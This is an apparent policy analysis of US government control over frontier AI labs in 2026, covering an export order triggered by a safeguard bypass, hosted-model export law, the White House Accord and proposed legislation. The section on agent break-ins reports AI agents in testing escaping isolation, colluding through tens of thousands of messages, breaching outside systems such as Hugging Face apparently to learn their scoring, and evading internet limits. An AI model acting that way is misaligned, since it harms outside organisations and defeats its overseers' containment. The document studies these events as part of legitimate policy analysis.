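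At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, which required it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter cited national security but gave no details, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one and used it to get the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials. Amazon both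 invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so it had reasons to protect the company and to expose its weaknesses.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that this bypass was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws. It wrote that recalling every model with such a weakness would essentially halt new releases by all frontier labs. After two weeks of further tests, it reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

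If this account is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and the government has not published its own. Officials may also have known something Anthropic did not. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China could use the bypass to access Mythos, but the sources are anonymous. Such a fear would explain the haste better than the Amazon report does, since a known group of attackers makes even a modest weakness urgent.

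Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards. Taking part in this voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic from an order three days after the launch.

### How the models came back

The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's Tom Brown that the company no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers around the world could use Fable 5 again from July 1.

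According to The Next Web, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to find and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help with standards for later models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong, which is odd if the original safeguards were weak enough to justify a recall.

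Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and advance copies of reports on attackers. It will set up teams to work on shared priorities and set aside significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this had been under way for nearly two years. The new commitments outlasted the license requirement, which supports Leicht's claim that such reversals are usually only partial.

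The episode also showed that nobody had a standard for how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began to draft one that scores a bypass on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do with other tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
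- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first question. But the companies are writing the standard, and it is not binding on them or the Commerce Department.

### Export law and hosted models

The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Export law can also apply inside the United States. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

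Anthropic's statements do not identify the regulation Commerce used. Lutnick's letter suggests a license requirement that applied to one company. The department can impose such a requirement by writing to the company directly, without first publishing a rule or holding a hearing. It used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. The export control law of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

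It is less clear whether a company can export a hosted model. Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and a customer in Paris receives only the model's answers. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider does not send the user "any commodity, software, or technology", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A lab could make the same argument about a hosted model, but the department could reply that an answer explaining how to break into a system is itself technology. No court had to decide the question, because Anthropic obeyed and the restriction soon ended.

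No published rule seems to tell a lab when it needs a license to offer a hosted model to foreigners. Companies that sold encryption software in the 1990s faced similar uncertainty. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts the remote use of advanced chips, but it applies only to chips and the servers that contain them. WilmerHale notes that Commerce had earlier supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate such access. The November rule also removes a control on model weights that dated from the last days of the Biden administration, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

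### Did the export order work as a veto?

A lab that has to satisfy officials before it can sell its product is subject to a veto, even if the law doesn't formally give officials one. Commerce acted after Fable 5's release and did not formally stop Anthropic from selling it to Americans, but nobody could use the model for 18 days. Anthropic could restore access only after it had changed its safeguards and accepted the government's terms.

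The veto depended partly on the lab being unable to verify its customers' nationality. A lab that could do this, much as banks verify identity, could have kept serving Americans, who would still have had the model that officials considered unsafe. But it would also have had to lock out its foreign employees. Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, and without them the lab would have found it hard to improve or repair the model.

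Two weeks later, the government restricted another model without issuing an order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback. Lutnick, whose department had just restricted a competitor's model, called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below its critical level for cyber capabilities. In its tests, the model found the beginnings of an attack on two web browsers but could not complete one.

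| Measure | Stage of control | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties, 2023–2025 | Visibility | Demand information about large training runs |
| CAISI agreements | Visibility | Test models that labs chose to submit |
| Objection to wider Mythos access, April 2026 | Conditional permission, without a clear legal basis | Oppose new users |
| Executive Order 14409 | Visibility, with some say over early access | Test models for up to 30 days and help choose trusted partners |
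| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Conditional permission | Keep both models offline until Anthropic met their terms |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Conditional permission, by informal pressure | Approve the first customers |
| Anthropic's commitments of June 30 | Visibility, with a little operational integration | Use some of the lab's staff and computing power for testing and joint research |

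The stages came in a different order from the one the Cairo Review predicted. Officials were objecting to new Mythos users before they had a framework for testing models, and the compulsory part of the visibility stage had disappeared the year before. Officials seem to have used whichever power was available when they became alarmed.

### Why the export order followed so soon

Timing explains much of the apparent reversal when an export order took Claude Fable 5 off the market ten days after the president disclaimed licensing. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so officials had no agreed procedure to follow when they heard about the bypass in June. Even a finished framework might not have helped, because it covers access before release and Fable 5 was already public. Officials could use export law to make a company act that same evening.

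Different agencies were also in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work under Section 3, and Commerce had only a consulting role, through NIST. But Commerce, under Lutnick, had the export powers. The infighting over the executive order makes it plausible that officials who had lost the argument for mandatory review still wanted to act when they had the chance. This is an inference, since no public record shows who proposed the letter.

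The administration's earlier hostility to Anthropic could also have contributed to the order. OpenAI received only a request two weeks later, but it had not yet launched its model and had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable order. A source told Axios that the government was reacting to "Mythos-like" capability and treated all models of that caliber the same way. A better test would be how officials respond to a similarly severe bypass in another lab's model after release. If they handled it by phone instead of issuing an order, hostility would look like a more important cause.

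### Should the government have a power to block?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed making inventors ask for permission. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that officials should deal with harms as they appear, largely through existing law. He argues that a government that bases its policy on the worst case will prevent the best case from happening. Officials also have more incentive to delay a model than to approve it, because the public will blame them for an attack that used a model they approved but will rarely notice the flaws that defenders failed to fix while a better model was delayed.

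The events of June gave this side new arguments. Fable 5 became unavailable because of a bypass that, according to Anthropic, mostly let users do routine defensive work. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that the country had had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or an appeals process, officials could favor one company over another, and the other would have little recourse. Some critics of OpenAI and Anthropic add that even well-designed rules would help the leading labs, because smaller competitors would find it harder to afford compliance.

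Anthropic agrees with much of the complaint about the process but draws the opposite conclusion. On the day it took Fable 5 offline, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A lab bears only part of the damage from misuse and loses sales while it waits, so it has reasons to release too early. Since the government can already block models by letter, supporters can also present a statute as a limit on officials. The statute could require officials to put their evidence in writing, meet a deadline and face an independent review.

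Thierer's side can answer that a statute would add a new power without removing the old one. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export law against hosted models, officials who lost under the new process could send another letter. Vague criteria in the statute would also make arbitrary decisions easier to defend in court. Whether a blocking law would restrain the government therefore depends on details that a general commitment to fairness does not specify.

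The two sides also disagree about how much harm could occur before officials act. The Fable order supports the case against review before release, since it showed that a lab can withdraw a hosted model within hours. If the government can force a withdrawal that quickly, waiting for evidence of harm is less risky than it would be with a drug that patients have already taken. But attackers keep whatever they learned while the model was online, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The case for blocking release is therefore strongest for open models and for systems so capable that a few days of misuse could cause lasting damage.

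Altman told Axios that after he first testified before Congress in 2023, he expected lawmakers to set up a basic framework for advanced AI. By September 2026 they had not done so. He thought the technology was changing too fast for them to know what to regulate.

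## From agent break-ins to a voluntary accord, July to December 2026

In June, officials blocked Claude Fable 5 because of what its users might do with it. In July, labs began to disclose that AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had reached outside computers without permission during testing or training. By early December, the most visible federal response was an unenforceable one-page agreement, although most of the scenario models suggest that such a scare would lead to much tighter federal control.

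### The break-ins

In the best-documented attack, on July 11–13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

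On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

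OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until July 20, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A government that relies on labs for information would therefore have learned of the connection late. The Cairo Review had predicted that this lack of information would lead officials to demand mandatory reports and inspectors. The testing set up by Executive Order 14409 would not have helped, because it begins only when a lab offers officials a model, and these agents were still running inside the labs.

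### The federal response

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the industry by the end of the summer. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the investigation covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. An investigation gives officials more information about the labs and could end in a lawsuit, but it does not let them decide what a lab trains.

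President Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, writing that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he has argued that Chinese companies could gain ground if American ones slow down, and that federal law enforcement is enough to handle people who misuse AI. The second argument doesn't fit the summer's incidents well, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have had no hacker to charge.

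On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company that signed agreed to:

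- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause about hacking, which shows that the drafters had the summer's incidents in mind. The Accord also covers training, which the June order doesn't. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) ends its summary of the Accord's terms with "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor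 and no common testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measure different things.

The signatories also said it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from labs in 2023, when models were much weaker. The same article describes state laws that go further by requiring transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. The scenario models focus on the federal government and mostly leave out state law as a route to binding rules.

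On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose main assignment is to write a report. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, which Congress created as a branch of the military. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator with no background in technology. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

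The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to describe AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and how officials could better use their existing powers to respond, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That could lead to a reporting system through which officials would learn more about these hacks.

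Since the announcement, Michael has threatened export controls, and administration officials have met the Accord's signatories. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that around the start of December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement in which they and eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The statement followed speculation that AI had helped produce mathematical results that weaken some encryption. Officials again relied on advice and cooperation, though in this case better encryption is also the most direct remedy.

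### What the labs asked for

Anthropic wanted the government to take more power than the government was willing to use. On June 10, two days before the Fable 5 order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under Anthropic's plan, a federal agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder notes that Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration as his example, because aircraft must pass inspection before they fly.

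In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. According to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

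1. **Risk assessment.** Labs assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators get access like an employee's, similar to the way supervisors work inside banks.
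4. **A speed limit.** A lab waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Officials block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

The power over internal training and use would extend conditional permission much further into the labs than anything officials did in June. It also fits the summer's incidents better than a pre-release review, because the agents involved had not yet been released. Under the Accord, only a company's own employees could stop it from carrying out a risky training run.

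Deciding when to use it would be the hard part. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and suggests that an agency such as CAISSI, the government's thinly funded testing center, should set them. OpenAI has since offered one possible measure, the "perplexity" of its base models over time, which tracks how well they predict text. But a model can predict text well without being dangerous, so officials would still need to test what it can do.

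OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Their proposal would cap AI capability, while Amodei wants it to increase more slowly and still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

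Anthropic has begun to follow its own principles voluntarily. It postponed pretraining, the longest stage of training, from November to January for its next frontier model, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

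Outsiders can check little of this. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start in January. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and its shares rose on the day the essay came out. The blogger accepts that some delay is real, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

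Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics think he asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company encourages its rivals to race by racing itself.

A lab could be right to want these rules even if its reasons are selfish. If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses ground to OpenAI and Google, while a law would slow all three. Antitrust law gives the labs another reason to prefer a statute. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Competitors face less antitrust risk when they follow a law than when they agree among themselves.

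### The elections, new bills and talks with China

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January, the new majority can hold investigations, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees.

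Voters were angrier about data centers than about frontier models. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that they approved bans or restrictions on data centers in at least 38 jurisdictions. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests, but that strong federal legislation is now much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and thinks Trump might even sign it.

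Several proposals are ready. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put into law measures much like the Accord's, including internal risk management, company governance and outside evaluation. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their AI does something that would be unlawful for a person. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that leading House Democrats have asked five labs to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

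These proposals would give officials very different amounts of control. A request for reports gives them only visibility, and a lab can decline it. Trahan's bill would let injured people sue, which might make labs more careful but would not give officials a veto. Cantwell's audits would amount to conditional permission only if failing one barred a lab from releasing its model.

The morning after the vote, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Trump reminded Congress of his veto the day after the election. One analyst quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing'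 AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects two years of confrontation and gridlock rather than a reversal of policy.

Limits on China are easier to adopt. Lawmakers are negotiating over three bills to tighten export controls on chips and other advanced technology, and may add them to a defense bill that has to pass before the end of the year. The Commerce Department's rule on remote use of advanced chips is already in force. The bills and the rule restrict who gets the hardware but let American labs decide what to train on it.

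The United States has also started talking to China about AI. On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country's labs may build.

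### Four explanations for the weak response

Trump may oppose regulation. The labs may have slowed down enough for officials to see no need to step in. Officials may fear that limits would let China win. Or government control may still be coming, but late. These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
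| The president's preferences | Trump vetoes or deters binding rules, while officials go on using single orders and private requests | He signs a law that lets an agency block models |
| Self-restraint by the labs | No binding rules while the labs keep their promises, and new ones soon after a lab breaks them | A lab openly abandons the Accord and officials do nothing |
| Fear of losing to China | Tighter chip exports and light rules at home, unless China accepts similar limits | Washington limits American labs without any Chinese commitment |
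| Delay before action | A law or binding order by the end of the year, even without another large incident | Neither exists by then, despite the hearings and the Force's report |

Trump's preferences explain the language of the Accord and his refusal to accept guardrails. But his Commerce Department kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days. He seems to object more to standing rules, which would also restrict his own officials, than to intervention. Such an administration would threaten export controls in private but veto a statute with published criteria, so labs could face more government control in 2027 without any new law.

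No official sent OpenAI a letter after the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps partly because officials had no suitable power. An export order can cut off foreign customers and employees, but the attack came from a test inside the company. Barring foreigners from the model would not have kept its agents inside the test. If this explanation is right, an incident involving a product already on sale would bring a much quicker response than a worse incident inside a lab.

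The labs' restraint made intervention less urgent, because officials who wanted OpenAI to stop could see it already doing so. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. After the September 20 incident it announced a broader pause for its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and Trump had rejected guardrails before the broader pause began. He argued that they were unnecessary in principle, not because of anything the labs had done. Amodei himself considers self-regulation insufficient, because one company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. The December 31 deadline for hiring auditors will give the first indication of whether officials respond when a company falls short.

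Fear of China is hard to separate from Trump's other views because he cites it as a reason for them. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Yet the same fear can support stricter rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead, which would give labs time to be careful. A government that accepted this argument would restrict both chips and labs. The 2027 defense bill offers a partial test. If Trump also resists its chip provisions, a general dislike of regulation would explain his position better than fear of China would.

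Delay explains Congress's inaction better than the White House's. Officials acted within three days of Fable 5's launch, so they can move quickly when they want to and have a suitable power. Congress usually can't, and the members elected in November have not yet taken their seats. Cheng and Katzke expected government involvement to grow over two to five years from 2024, so five quiet months are weak evidence against their model.

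The explanation needs a deadline, because without one anyone could defend a failed prediction by saying that control will come later. The end of 2027 is a fair one, since by then the new Congress will have had a full year and officials will have had the Force's report for about 11 months. If both chambers passed a bill and Trump blocked it, that would support the explanation as it applies to Congress, but it would also show that his preferences were still enough to keep the labs free of binding federal rules.

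## The causal steps from security concern to state control

In June a report about one model's safeguards led the government to force Fable 5 offline within hours. In September, after AI agents had attacked a company and probed government websites, it settled for a one-page promise. One way to compare such different results is to split the path from concern to control into seven steps and look for the one that failed:

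1. A capability becomes visible to officials through a test, a product launch or an attack.
2. Officials treat it as a security matter, and not only as a question of consumer protection or economic growth.
3. A trigger occurs that makes them decide now.
4. They judge existing measures insufficient.
5. They have a suitable legal power and choose to use it.
6. The lab complies, bargains or sues.
7. The control lasts or lapses.

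Most of these steps depend on what officials believe, which may be wrong. The steps do not lead to state control if one of them does not happen, or if it happens in a way that gives the government no say over the lab.

### Where the chains broke

The table applies the steps to the historical cases, the events of 2026 and the main models. For the models, the last column gives the step each one explains least well.

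| Case or model | Capability seen | Security matter | Trigger | Old measures judged too weak | Legal power | Response | Control lasted | Break or weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Nothing new | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complied | 26 months | Congress ended it |
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperated | Yes, for weapons | None for weapons |
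| Steel mills, 1952 | Nothing new | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claimed | Sued | 8 weeks | No valid power |
| Encryption, 1976–2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | All three | About 24 years | Foreign products and lawsuits wore it down |
| Intel, 2025 | Nothing new | Partly | Yes | Yes | Grants | Bargained | Stake remains | The stake gives little say |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Sued | Ban remains | The ban pushed the lab away |
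| June 2026 executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Voluntary only | Took part | So far | No compulsory power |
| Fable 5 export order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complied, then bargained | 18 days | Lapsed, but left commitments |
| Agent break-ins, 2026 | Late | Partly | Yes | No | None used | Signed the Accord | Never began | Existing measures judged enough |
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left open | Labs merge | Until the danger passes | Legal power |
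| Cheng and Katzke | Yes | Yes | In examples | Yes | Many levers | Barely covered | Barely covered | Response and duration |
| Gradual stages, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Four kinds | Yes | In outline | In outline | Barely covered | Duration |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly a contract | Cooperates | On paper, in one ending | Rivals' consent to a merger |

In 2026, officials were usually alarmed, and the cases differ mostly in whether they thought existing measures were enough. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the June executive order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In September, Trump still considered law enforcement enough. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference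 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the Accord gives no public authority the role of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. OpenAI had confirmed days earlier that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but this did not persuade the White House that it needed a new power.

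Two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had needed to go as far as it did with Anthropic. Judge Lin found no record that officials had considered anything milder. The appeals court accepted that the department had shown that less restrictive alternatives were unavailable, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because of the security concerns. For a causal model, the relevant fact is that officials believed, or at least claimed, that milder measures would fail, while a judge's view of that claim matters at a later step, when the lab sues.

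The legal powers available to officials also shape what they ask for. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the government justified the Fable 5 order by a concern over "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the 2018 export control law. Officials worried about a bypass that any user could exploit, but they restricted foreigners because the law they had was about foreigners.

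Using a legal power can also strengthen it. If the September ruling applies to other American suppliers, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests it may, the government will enter the next dispute with a stronger legal power than it had in the last. When officials rely on two laws at once, a lab has to win its challenges under both. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

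The table can't show how often a security concern leads to control, because it includes only chains that went far enough to attract attention. If an NSA analyst worried about a model in 2025 and her supervisor told her to forget it, the chain ended there and left no public trace.

The steps also don't always come in order. According to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March put AI at the center of national security and named China as the most prominent competitor. Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, so officials had accepted AI in general as a security matter before they saw the capability that alarmed them.

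### How an issue becomes a security matter

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitization theory in the 1990s. They argued that a danger, however large, becomes a security issue only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. In most countries, for example, traffic accidents kill far more people than terrorism, but governments rarely declare emergencies over them.

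*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the parts of securitization: an actor who claims there is a threat, the threat itself, the "referent object" that needs protection, the extraordinary measures, and the audience. The claim alone is only a "securitizing move". It succeeds if it persuades the audience, but that does not prove the threat is real.

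Mahmood (2026) made such a move on May 15, 2026, when he wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that AI product releases "are now national security events". His publisher, the America First Policy Institute, was close to Trump, which gave him a plausible chance of reaching the audience that mattered. The threat was AI that can find thousands of flaws in infrastructure that people thought was secure, and the referent object was the nation.

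An audience can accept that something is a security concern without accepting exceptional measures to address it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks preceded the canceled signing in May. The order Trump signed in June accepted that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations" (quoted in Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026), but it imposed no exceptional measure on the labs.

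The theory explains the Fable 5 order less well. Commerce imposed an exceptional measure by private letter, without first persuading Congress or the public, because it needed only an audience inside the government. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, argue that officials also turn issues into security matters through routine practices such as screening, surveillance and paperwork, without dramatic speeches. That version fits soft nationalization better, since clearances and testing agreements can accumulate without anyone declaring an emergency.

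Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the media. They distinguished threat language, which names an adversary and justifies urgent exceptions, from risk language, which describes conditions that could cause harm and calls for precautions. Among the government texts, the contrast was clearest between Biden's 2023 executive order and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

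| Share of coded passages | Biden's order, 2023 | Commission report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference may come from the institutions' mandates, the politics of each administration, or both, but they call the evidence on administrations inconclusive. Two documents are too few to separate these explanations, and word counts don't show that the words caused any policy.

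Their more useful claim for a scenario model is that some measures need more alarm than others. Governments can require reports on large training runs through normal politics, much as they do for drugs and aircraft. A system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some capability would probably need securitization first. If so, governments can gain visibility into AI development without much alarm, but the later stages of control require someone to convince others that survival is at stake.

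*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that an abstract threat meets little resistance when people have no direct experience that contradicts it. Few voters have seen an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Officials should therefore find it easier to justify exceptional control over cyber models than over chatbots that people use for homework.

Even complete success at this step does not determine which policy follows. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that their rhetoric about AI is similar but their practice differs. It argues that securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but not much about how governments turn the threat into measures. That depends largely on institutions, so the chain treats the legal power as a separate step.

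### When security language protects the labs

Treating AI as a security matter has so far made control more likely, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the opposite effect. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules because they would let its rival win. People who hold this belief think each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk.

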